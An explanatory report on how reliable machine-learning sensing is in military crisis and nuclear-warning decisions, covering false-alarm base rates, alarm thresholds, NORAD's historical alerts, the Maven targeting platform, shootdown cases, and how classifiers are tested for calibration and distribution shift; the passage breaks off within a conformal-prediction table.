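# The reliability of machine-learning sensing in crisis escalation decisions

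## From sensor reading to crisis decision

Machine-learning sensing uses programs trained on examples to identify objects and events in sensor data, such as a ship in a satellite photograph or the heat of a rocket engine in an infrared image. Armed forces and intelligence agencies adopted it because their satellites, drones and radars collect far more data than people can examine. In a crisis, someone deciding whether to board a ship, shoot down an aircraft or launch a weapon may receive these results and need to know how much to trust them.

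A crisis is a confrontation between states in which leaders see a real danger of fighting and have little time to choose. Much of the worry about bad sensor readings is about inadvertent escalation, a rise in the level of conflict that neither side intended. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) uses the term more narrowly in a 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear risk. There it means that a state's actions lead to escalation it did not expect, probably because they crossed a rival's threshold, while "accidental" escalation comes from mistaken or unauthorized acts. A false warning can contribute to either kind, so the broader definition is better for discussing sensing.

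Experts disagree on whether machine sensing makes crises safer. Hays (2026) argues in *On the Precipice* that well-designed AI could give leaders more time to confer by making warning data clearer. SIPRI, however, warns that faster systems may push leaders to react sooner and miscalculate.

Automatic warning is much older than machine learning. Hays's study of American nuclear command, published by the Federation of American Scientists, starts with the SAGE air-defense network of the 1950s, which used large computers to process radar data. By the 1970s, the Defense Support Program, a constellation of American infrared satellites, was automatically separating missile plumes from background clutter. Engineers wrote the rules for these systems, whereas a machine-learning program derives its rules from labeled examples. This helps it handle messy data but makes its mistakes harder to predict.

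### The chain

Suppose an infrared satellite records a bright spot over land. Before that reading can influence a president or a ship's captain, it passes through several people and machines, each of which can add an error.

In the first step, detection, software compares each patch of the image with its surroundings and with earlier images, and keeps only the patches that are hot enough, or change fast enough, to count as possible events. If it drops a faint missile plume, no later step can recover it. Because the sensor measures heat, the software also keeps harmless heat sources, and a later step has to decide whether the source is a missile. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) notes that the Defense Support Program's sensors picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions as well.

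A classifier is a program that assigns a label such as "missile launch" or "warship" to sensor data, along with a confidence score, often a number between 0 and 1. Labels with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten. Testers have to measure how well the scores match results, which is called calibration. A false alarm is a warning of something that is not there, and a miss is a failure to warn of something that is. Hays lists solar reflections, space debris and enemy decoys among the things that can be mistaken for a threat.

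Sensor fusion then combines the satellite's reading with others. A ground radar, such as those in Alaska, Greenland and northern England that watch the polar routes, may pick up the rising object. Radar detects reflected radio waves, not heat, so a sunlit cloud that causes a false satellite detection should not cause one on radar. This benefit depends on the fusion software matching the right readings. The software can pair a radar track with the wrong hot spot, or count one source twice because its data arrived by two routes.

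A person or a program then writes a report of the result. The report adds the place, the time and the recent history of the site, but it can easily omit the score and the runner-up labels. A false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 is a recent example of a problem at this step. Software has begun to take over the writing too. The US Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with an application inside the Maven Smart System, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

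Interpretation means working out what the event means for the crisis. A correctly labeled launch may be a test, a space launch, an attack on a third country or the start of a war. Even with flawless data, a leader can choose the wrong explanation. This is a misperception, a wrong belief about what another state is doing or intends. In the United States, officials interpret warnings in a series of secure calls known as threat conferences. According to Hays, they assess the warning data in the early calls, hold a missile attack conference if the evidence of a launch grows stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in the final calls. They may have 15 to 30 minutes for all of this in an intercontinental attack, and only minutes if the attack comes from a submarine or a nearby country.

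Five steps separate the sensor from the person who decides. If each step were correct 95% of the time and errors were independent, the whole chain would be correct about 77% of the time. Real chains can be more or less reliable than this. A second sensor or a skeptical officer can catch an earlier mistake, but a wrong label reported with confidence can mislead everyone later in the chain.

The same links apply to a radar reading at sea. A radar satellite records a bright return on the water, and a classifier labels it "warship." Fusion software then checks the position against signals from the Automatic Identification System, which ships use to broadcast their identity and position by radio, and finds no match. The crew may be hiding, or the transmitter may be broken, and the radar return cannot show which.

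### Why accuracy says little

Vendors and journalists often report a classifier's accuracy, the share of all readings it labels correctly. This figure can be misleading. Suppose a satellite records 10,000 hot spots, 10 of which are missile launches.

| | A launch took place | No launch took place |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 9 correct warnings | 90 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 1 miss | 9,900 correct dismissals |

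This classifier is right in 9,909 of 10,000 cases, an accuracy of about 99.1 percent, yet 90 of its 99 warnings are false. A program that never issued a warning would have a higher accuracy, 99.9 percent, and would miss every launch. Anyone judging a system therefore needs separate figures for misses and false alarms, because the many easy dismissals hide both in a single accuracy figure.

### Where armed forces use it

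Missile warning allows the least time for a decision and has to detect the rarest event. The American system relies on ground radars and on infrared satellites, which Hays expects to give the first sign of an attack. SIPRI points out that the United States uses its satellites to detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Albon reports that they detected missile launches in Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. Conventional wars thus provide real launches to learn from, though the missiles have shorter ranges than the ones that matter most.

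Most ships and aircraft pose no threat, and the hard part of tracking them is keeping each one correctly identified over hours or days as they cross paths, turn and drop out of range. One common method is to learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. However, a ship's being off its usual route does not show that it is hostile.

The difficulty in searching satellite imagery is its volume. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. A classifier can search the images and flag those worth reviewing. But analysts who open only the flagged images will find many false alarms and hardly ever find a relevant image that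 the classifier failed to flag.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system of this sort is the American Maven Smart System, a software platform for conventional targeting rather than nuclear warning. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyze drone footage with computer vision, the branch of machine learning that deals with images. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industrial partner.

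The Maven platform combines data from many sources and marks possible targets. CSIS reports that in 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications among its inputs, all of which appear on one map. Computer-vision models look for possible targets in satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. A person is supposed to confirm or reject the label. The platform has since added language models, which a former Maven technology chief described as able to absorb thousands of detections and look for patterns over time.

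CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which an operator uses one program to select a detected target, marked with a yellow box, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Staff previously transferred detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. This was slow, but it gave people chances to ask questions.

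CSIS estimates that the platform has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

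Those are measures of speed and staffing. CSIS adds that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigor, but gives no error rates to support this. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, investigated Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The monitoring group Airwars carried the investigation as *Maven's dawn*. The rise in deaths leaves the claim of better accuracy without support, though it does not prove that Maven caused the rise.

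In the worst known error of the Iran campaign, an American cruise missile hit a school in Minab on February 28 and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a base, had become a school. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and it remains unclear what part AI played, if any. Even if a classifier had labeled every building there correctly, the school would still have been a target because the map was out of date.

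### What is public and what is secret

As of early 2026, the public record showed the United States exploring the use of AI in nuclear warning. Hays writes that developers are looking at AI to combine sensor data and filter out false positives, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that distinguish missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. The United States had made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use.

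*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would fuse radar, video, satellite imagery and classified reports on missile and space threats into "confidence-scored alerts." The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. The alerts are meant for both human analysts and automated workflows. The solicitation is evidence of what the Pentagon wants and of what existing tools do badly, in this case telling closely spaced objects apart, but not of what anyone has fielded.

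The Pentagon's rules for certifying nuclear command systems are classified, so outsiders cannot check what error rate, if any, a classifier would have to meet. According to Hays, the current infrared warning satellites have been certified, but newer networks of many smaller satellites may contribute data without certification. Machine learning could therefore affect nuclear warning through a peripheral data feed, without anyone having decided to give it a central role.

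China publishes less about its systems but a surprising amount about what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the People's Liberation Army issued in 2023 and 2024. The requests cover recognizing targets in optical and radar satellite images, finding submarines by sound, learning normal ship traffic and fusing data from many sensors to follow ships. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues had no access to classified documents, and a request is not evidence that anything was delivered or is in use in a Chinese warning center.

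### What a warning can set off

Some responses to a warning can be reversed. Pointing another sensor at the spot takes few resources. Moving a satellite burns fuel, but its operators can usually move it back. US Space Command practiced such maneuvers in September 2026 with the last two Defense Support Program satellites, shortly before their retirement.

The American alert scale runs from DEFCON 5, peacetime readiness, to DEFCON 1, when nuclear war is imminent or under way. A government can always lower its alert level after raising it, but by then the other side may have detected the change and raised its own. Sending bombers into the air is about as reversible as raising an alert, because commanders can recall them.

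Boarding a ship is harder to reverse, though the boarding party can leave and the government can apologize if nobody has fired. Shooting down an aircraft is irreversible. So is launching an intercontinental missile, because, as Hays notes, its owners cannot disable it in flight. Under launch on warning, a state fires its nuclear weapons after it detects an attack but before anything lands, so it must decide based on sensor readings that no explosion has confirmed. The US government deliberately keeps it unclear whether its plans rely mainly on launching on warning, waiting until the first detonations, or waiting until the whole attack is over.

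## Setting the alarm threshold

A classifier gives each event a score, and someone has to choose the alarm threshold, the score above which an event triggers a warning. Older systems without machine learning have a threshold too, though it may be a limit on heat or speed instead of confidence.

Radar engineers studied where to set the alarm threshold during and after the Second World War, when operators had to tell aircraft from noise, and their work grew into signal detection theory. The theory starts from the fact that scores for harmless events and attacks overlap. Most sunlit clouds score low and most missile plumes score high, but a few clouds score higher than the faintest plumes. Lowering the threshold detects more plumes but also causes more false alarms from clouds.

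A hypothetical warning system processes 10,000 harmless events a year. At its current setting, it raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of them, or 10 a year, and detects 99 percent of attacks. If the scores for harmless events and for attacks form two bell curves of equal width, these two rates determine how far apart the curves are, and therefore the false-alarm and detection rates at any other setting.

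| Threshold | False alarms per year | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 100 | 99.9% |
| Current | 10 | 99% |
| Higher | 1 | 95.5% |

Moving to the higher setting removes nine false alarms a year but raises the chance of missing an attack from 1 percent to 4.5 percent. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis on missile warning, describes the same trade-off for nuclear retaliation and concludes that reducing one error must increase the other. This is true only while the sensor and classifier stay the same, because improving either one moves the curves further apart. If they were about 12 percent further apart, this system could have one false alarm a year and still catch 99 percent of attacks.

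A claim of fewer false alarms is incomplete without the miss rate. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. A drop in false tracks could mean that the software distinguishes missiles from other objects better, or only that someone has raised the threshold.

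### How often an alarm is true

The table leaves out the figure a decision-maker most needs, which is the probability that a particular alarm is true. That depends on the base rate, how often attacks happen at all. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000. On average the system then produces 0.00099 true alarms a year (0.001 × 0.99) and 10 false ones:

0.00099 / (0.00099 + 10) ≈ 0.0001

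About 1 alarm in 10,000 is true.

Now suppose there is a crisis, and the chance of an attack this week is 1 in 100. In one week the system produces 0.0099 true alarms on average and 10/52, or about 0.19, false ones:

0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.19) ≈ 0.05

The same alarm now has about a 5 percent chance of being true, roughly 500 times higher than before, although the sensor has not improved. The whole change comes from the estimate of the danger, which people base on intelligence reports, speeches, troop movements and their own fears.

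Leaders may misjudge the chance of an attack. If they put the chance of one this week at 1 in 10 when it is really 1 in 100, they will think the alarm has a 34 percent chance of being true. Overestimating the threat makes them more likely to believe a false alarm, and nothing on the screen will show them their mistake.

A classifier's confidence score cannot replace this calculation. Because real launches are rare, developers may train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of launches and harmless events. In data with that balance, about 90 percent of the events that score 0.9 may be launches. In the invented system's ordinary year, only 1 event in 10 million is an attack, so the same score would correspond to an attack probability of about 9 in 10 million.

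The United States once made tension part of its formula for assessing attack warnings. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”*, quote Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, on the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning organization. According to Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. During severe tension, one false alarm from one kind of sensor could have convinced NORAD that a Soviet attack was under way. In a nuclear crisis, NORAD was even prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

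Tension is legitimate evidence, but the formula erred by giving it a fixed and very large weight. In the invented crisis week, there is still a 95 percent chance that nobody has attacked, even given both tension and one alarm.

### When to act on a warning

Even a 5 percent chance of attack may justify some action. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) write in *Prove It Before You Use It* that a president must avoid both failing to launch when a warning is real and launching an irretrievable strike when it is false. How much certainty to demand depends on how bad each mistake would be.

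Let p be the probability that the warning is true. Let L_miss be the loss from failing to act on a true warning, and L_false the loss from acting on a false one, each measured against the result of the right choice. Acting loses (1 − p) × L_false on average, and not acting loses p × L_miss. Acting is better when

p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false

which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

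If the two losses are equal, p has to exceed 50 percent. The next table applies the rule to the invented system.

| A miss is... | Act if p exceeds | Ordinary year (p = 0.01%) | Crisis week (p = 5%) | Crisis week, danger overestimated tenfold (p = 34%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as bad as a false alarm | 50% | No | No | No |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | No | Yes | Yes |

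Two officials who fully agree about the sensor and the danger can still disagree about what to do in the crisis week if one thinks a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 99 times as bad. More testing of the classifier will not settle that disagreement. The problem in the middle row is different, because the overestimate alone changes the answer from "no" to "yes."

The losses are hard to determine for nuclear weapons. L_miss is what a government loses by retaliating later or not at all. It does not include all the damage from the incoming attack, since firing back does not stop warheads already in flight. In the 1970s American planners feared that L_miss would be enormous, because a surprise attack might destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos and leave the country unable to retaliate. Falcone and colleagues reply that hundreds of those missiles would probably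 survive, citing simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If that is right, L_miss is smaller than the planners thought, and a president should require a higher p before launching.

Soviet planners also thought they had less to lose by waiting. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a Soviet document suggesting that they expected only about 15 percent of their mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet procedures let leaders delay the decision until an attack was confirmed, typically by detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even so, Podvig thinks a false alarm would be significantly more dangerous during a crisis.

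The rule gives a different cutoff for each possible response, since a mistaken phone call does far less harm than a mistaken launch. It leaves out waiting for a second sensor, which may be the best choice if there is time.

### American missile warnings, 1977 to 1984

The best public record of a warning system's alarms comes from NORAD in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The system, which used no machine learning, compared the infrared signature of each hot spot with those of earlier Soviet launches, and officers judged the matches. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that the system had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without swamping its operators with irrelevant detections, and they call achieving this balance "a continuing problem."

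When a detection needed evaluation, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference. Most of these were routine. Officers called them for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, or because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor. A smaller number dealt with possible threats to North America. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people. Marsh gives NORAD's figures:

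| Year | Routine conferences | Possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The only figure for 1984 is combined with those for earlier years. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launch on warning, cites the Center for Defense Information's count of 20,784 "false indications" of missile attack from 1977 through 1984, more than 5 percent of which needed a second look. A total that large must include the routine conferences, many of which were never indications of an attack.

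Possible threats rose almost sixfold in six years. Marsh offers three explanations other than a worsening system: NORAD had brought more sensitive sensors into use, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The yearly totals do not show how much each change contributed. The zeros after 1980 are also ambiguous, because by 1985 the commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm the launch. An event that once led to a threat assessment conference might therefore no longer do so.

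Estimates of the danger depend heavily on what counts as a false alarm. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that, under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack about half the time. Marsh had objected to earlier work by Crissey and Sennott because it treated every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. By that definition, there were 999 false alarms from 1977 to 1983. Marsh counted only the six that reached a threat assessment conference, or about one a year.

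Even those six had different kinds of causes. Hart and Goldwater list the causes of the four in 1979 and 1980. In one, a radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Another followed a real launch of four Soviet missiles, which was for troop training and posed no threat. The other two started inside the warning network, when someone fed in simulated attack data by mistake and when a computer chip failed seven months later. Changing the sensors' threshold would not have prevented either of those two.

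### The February 2023 shoot-downs

NORAD's more recent trouble began with a threshold that was too high. Its radars receive far more returns than operators can use, so settings called velocity gates discard the slow-moving ones. These are ordinary radar filters, not machine learning. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, explained in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that operators filter out whatever does not fit the threats they expect. This filtering can easily remove the return from a balloon drifting with the wind. Four balloons had approached or crossed the United States in earlier years without NORAD detecting them at the time, according to Erickson's summary of a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023).

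On February 4, 2023, American forces shot down a large Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. NORAD adjusted its radar gates to show smaller and slower objects and soon began to find them. Fighters shot one down over Alaska on February 10, another over the Yukon on February 11 and a third over Lake Huron on February 12, according to testimony to the House of Commons of Canada (2023).

Erickson (2023), in *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, reproduces the Pentagon's briefing from the night of the last shoot-down. Dalton said the enhanced radar might at least partly explain the increase in detections. General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, credited the new gates and added that people were on heightened alert for such objects. In earlier years NORAD had sent fighters after unexplained radar tracks and sometimes attributed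 them to birds or weather, but now it had more detections and a reason to think the next object might be Chinese.

The new tracks were faint. Fighters sent to look for the third object over Montana could not find it before dark, and the radar operators lost it too. An intermittent contact appeared overnight farther east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but could not confirm this. He did not know what the three objects were or how they stayed in the air, and he considered none of them a military threat. The government shot them down as a precaution, because they were flying near sensitive military sites and at heights where they might endanger airliners. Task & Purpose reported one theory that the Yukon object was a hobby balloon launched by a club in Illinois.

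The rule for acting could justify these decisions even if p was tiny. Shooting down a small, unmanned object over water or empty land does little harm, so L_false was low as long as the pilots were right about what they were attacking. But acting on this reasoning would be disastrous if there were people on board.

### Flight PS752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defense crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 after it took off from Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. The crew was using a Tor-M1, a mobile missile launcher with its own radar. None of the published explanations for the shootdown involves machine learning.

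Iran had good reason to expect an attack. Hours earlier, it had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in response to the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its military was at its "highest level of readiness," according to Vatican News' *Iran says human error to blame for downing of Ukrainian plane* (2020).

Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved its launcher at 04:54 that morning and had not realigned it with north, according to FlightGlobal.

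A 105-degree error probably made an airliner coming from the airport, to the southeast, seem to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, according to the Canadian report *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) recounts that Iran eventually admitted it had mistaken the plane for an American missile.

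The crew tried to report the threat within 30 seconds of detecting it, but the message never reached the air-defense coordination center. Janes (2020) points out that the center had cleared the flight and might have noticed the alignment error. The crew then fired two missiles without approval. Four other flights had left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39, after the launcher moved, and it is unclear why the crew singled out this one, according to FlightGlobal. The Canadian report states that the misalignment should have been obvious to the unit's commanders.

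The chance that a given radar contact was part of an attack differed from the chance of an attack that night. As an invented example, suppose the crew put the chance of a one-missile attack before dawn at 50%, and ten airliners would take off in the same period. On average, only 1 contact in 21 would be a missile. A larger attack would raise that share, but a crew near a working international airport should still expect many airliners. The false bearing made this airliner look different from the others.

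Expectation can also lead people to misread accurate sensor data. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew had been warned of a possible Iranian attack, shot down an Iranian airliner with nearly 300 people on board. According to Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, the ship's data correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew read it as descending toward them. In effect, they counted their fear of an attack twice, first in judging how likely an attack was and again in reading the evidence.

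### Ignored alarms and silent systems

If a threshold is too low, the people who receive the alarms stop taking them seriously. An officer watching the hypothetical system would see 10 false alarms a year and wait about 1,000 years, on average, for a true one, so dismissing alarms would soon become a habit. A supervisor can check the logs for signs of this, such as officers closing alarms without opening the sensor data, or spending less time on each alarm even though the alarms have become no easier to judge.

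A threshold that is too high is harder to notice than one that is too low, because operators see no alarms whether the system is missing threats or there are none to detect. NORAD learned about the four earlier balloons only afterward. Falcone and colleagues warn that a long run of correct "no attack" readings may also lead operators to overrate a machine-learning warning system.

One check is to see whether the system detects launches that people already know about. Marsh writes that NORAD did this with missile tests, running them through its normal evaluation even when intelligence had reported them in advance. If the system missed a test, operators would learn before a real attack that the threshold was too high or a sensor too weak. But a test launch is a single missile on a familiar path. Nobody has recorded a mass nuclear attack, so a real system's equivalent of the invented 99 percent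 would have to come largely from simulations.

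## Testing the classifier on unfamiliar and deceptive data

The invented warning system caught 99 percent of attacks and raised 10 false alarms a year. Real figures like these come from tests, and they hold only while the data the system receives in use resemble the test data. Engineers call a difference between the two "distribution shift". New terrain, a new sensor, a change in the weather or an opponent's deception can cause it.

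In 2021, the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had been trained to find one surface-to-surface missile at a time in data from a sensor with a slanted view. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent. He blamed the training data.

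Simpson did not say how many images were used. The angle and the number of missiles both changed, so nobody can tell from his account which one lowered the accuracy. He was rightly more worried by the program's confidence than by its low accuracy. An operator can work around a program that is often wrong if its confidence scores drop when it is wrong, but these scores apparently stayed high.

### Holding back regions, seasons and sensors

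Testers usually train a classifier on a random nine-tenths of the labeled images and test it on the rest, but with satellite images this makes the test too easy. One pass over a harbor yields many overlapping images under the same sun, so a random split puts near-copies of the test images into the training set. Testers should instead hold back whole regions, and then whole seasons and whole sensors.

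*ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in aerial photographs, offers a good test design. It leaves one city out of the training data, tests the program on that city, and repeats this for every city. It then compares each result with the score of a program whose training data included that city. The difference measures how much performance drops in an unfamiliar place. The same method works for a missile classifier if winter data, or data from the newest satellite, is left out of training and used for the test.

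Accuracy can fall sharply in a new place. *FOTBCD* (2026), a French national dataset for spotting new and demolished buildings, measures overlap, which is the area that both the program and the correct answer mark as changed, divided by the area that either marks. A perfect score is 1. Programs trained on two datasets from much smaller areas scored only 0.30 and 0.34 on the French images. Training on the varied French data gave 0.70 on one of the smaller datasets, but only 0.30 on the other. Varied training data therefore helps, but not reliably enough to replace testing in the new place.

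Other tests have found smaller losses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) reports that eight satellite-image models lost roughly 15 to 20 percent of their performance in the EarthShift benchmark, which tested them on places, sensors and periods they had not trained on. A model with that average loss could still be useless in some places.

Radar images depend on the viewing angle even more than photographs do. They record reflections from edges and corners, so a vehicle that turns a few degrees can produce a different pattern of bright spots. MSTAR, an American collection from the 1990s, is the best-known public test of radar target recognition, but its standard version barely tests this sensitivity to angle. The radar points down at military vehicles at 17 degrees in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images, and programs routinely score above 95 percent. Part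 of that accuracy may come from the background, because different vehicles stood on different ground and a program can learn the ground. A harder test would use much steeper angles, new ground, vehicles with open hatches or added fuel drums, and a different radar.

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so users can ask them to find things outside a fixed list of labels. This may help in unfamiliar places. *OVerSeeC* (2026) used one such model, CLIPSeg, in a program that plans routes from satellite images. In regions unlike the fixed-label models' training data, the program marked roads and trails with an overlap of 0.57, compared with 0.48 for the best fixed-label model. One fixed-label model did better on water, scoring 0.80 to the program's 0.67.

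Finding a road is much easier than telling a missile launcher from a mobile crane, so these scores do not carry over to military targets. A model that accepts any question also needs a separate test, in which testers ask it to find a launcher in images that contain none and count how often it marks something anyway.

### Counting false alarms by the day

A watch officer cannot predict how busy the night will be from the percentage of images wrongly flagged, because the number of false alarms also depends on how many images arrive. A program that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless images will raise about 50 false alarms a day if the satellite sends 50,000 images a day. Testers also need a rule for what counts as one alarm. A sunlit cloud that appears in 200 successive frames should count once, or the total will depend mostly on how often the sensor takes a picture.

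The best way to get the daily figure is to run the classifier on live data alongside the existing system, without showing its output to the people on duty. A 30-day trial is too short, because the invented system, with its 10 false alarms a year, would have about a 44 percent chance of producing none in that time. To be 95 percent sure that a system's true rate is below one a year, testers would need about three years without a false alarm.

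### Calibration when the weather changes

The usual measure of how badly a classifier's scores match its results is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort the readings into groups with similar scores, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share that is right, and average the gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all readings) × |share right − average score|

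Suppose a classifier labels 100 images. It gives 60 of them scores of about 0.9, and 45 of those labels (75 percent) are right. The other 40 images get scores of about 0.6, and 24 of those labels (60 percent) are right.

ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.09

If Simpson meant that his program's average score was 0.9, its calibration error was at least 0.65.

A classifier can have a low calibration error without being useful. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a program can be calibrated by giving the base rate as its answer to every input, which doesn't help anyone tell one input from another. When events are rare, a low error can also hide many false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 hot spots, only 9 of 99 warnings were true. If every warning had a score of 0.9, the gap between the score and the share of true warnings would be 0.81. But warnings make up less than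 1 percent of the readings, so they would add only 0.008 to the overall error. Anyone given a calibration figure for a warning system should ask for the figure for warnings alone.

Lehmann and colleagues tested how calibration changes as image quality declines. They took 16 encoders, programs that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on the output of each. Average accuracy was 84 percent on clean images from four datasets. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

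| Added problem | Accuracy at grade 3 | Accuracy at grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

Part of this loss is unavoidable, since at grade 5 the cloud covers the whole image. The real failure is that the scores fell much less than the accuracy. The average calibration error was below 0.04 on clean images. At grade 3 of cloud, it was 0.40 for encoders trained on satellite and aerial images and 0.24 for those trained on ordinary photographs. The specialized encoders were no more accurate in bad conditions and their scores were further off, although a buyer might expect them to cope better.

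The usual corrections helped little. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all the scores by a single number so that they match the results on a set of clean images, left the specialized encoders almost unchanged under grade 3 cloud, at 0.403 instead of 0.400. Averaging several classifiers helped somewhat in moderate cloud but made at least one encoder worse in the heaviest cloud. A more elaborate statistical method cut the error under heavy cloud by about half but tripled it on clean images.

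The clouds were artificial, and Lehmann and colleagues trained only the last step of each classifier, so a fully retrained one might do better. Buyers will struggle to find out from published papers whether it would. Of 152 papers that introduced satellite-image models of this kind, none reported a calibration measure.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained on ten labels will assign one of them to any object, even one unlike anything in its training data, so it needs a way to withhold an answer. The simplest is to pass the least confident readings to a person, which works only if confidence falls when the classifier is wrong. When Lehmann and colleagues dropped the least confident 10 percent of readings, accuracy on the rest improved in mild conditions, but the gain shrank to nothing as conditions got worse. The classifier gave wrong answers with scores above 0.9 on about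 10 percent of all test images, even though the encoder's internal representations of these images were far from those of the clean versions.

Those internal numbers may be a better signal than the score. A separate detector can compare an image's numbers with those that the training images produced, and flag the image if its numbers are far from all of them. Lehmann and colleagues cite one such detector, TARDIS, which its developers tested on 17 kinds of shift in satellite images. Lehmann and colleagues consider it an open question whether such signals can also correct the confidence scores.

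Testers can evaluate a detector by running it on images from a region or season that the classifier never saw and counting how many it flags. They then count how many familiar images it flags by mistake. If 50,000 familiar images arrive each day, a detector that flags 80 percent of unfamiliar snowy images and 5 percent of familiar ones would mistakenly send 2,500 familiar images to an analyst daily.

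### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single label with a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. It can be added to any classifier after training.

Engineers take 99 labeled images that the classifier did not train on. For each image, they calculate a strangeness value, which is 1 minus the score the classifier gave the correct label. They sort the 99 values from lowest to highest and take the 90th, which in this example is 0.8. The set for a new image then includes every label with a strangeness of 0.8 or less, meaning a score of at least 0.2.

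| Label | Score | Strangeness | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Fuel truck | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Crane | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Bus | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

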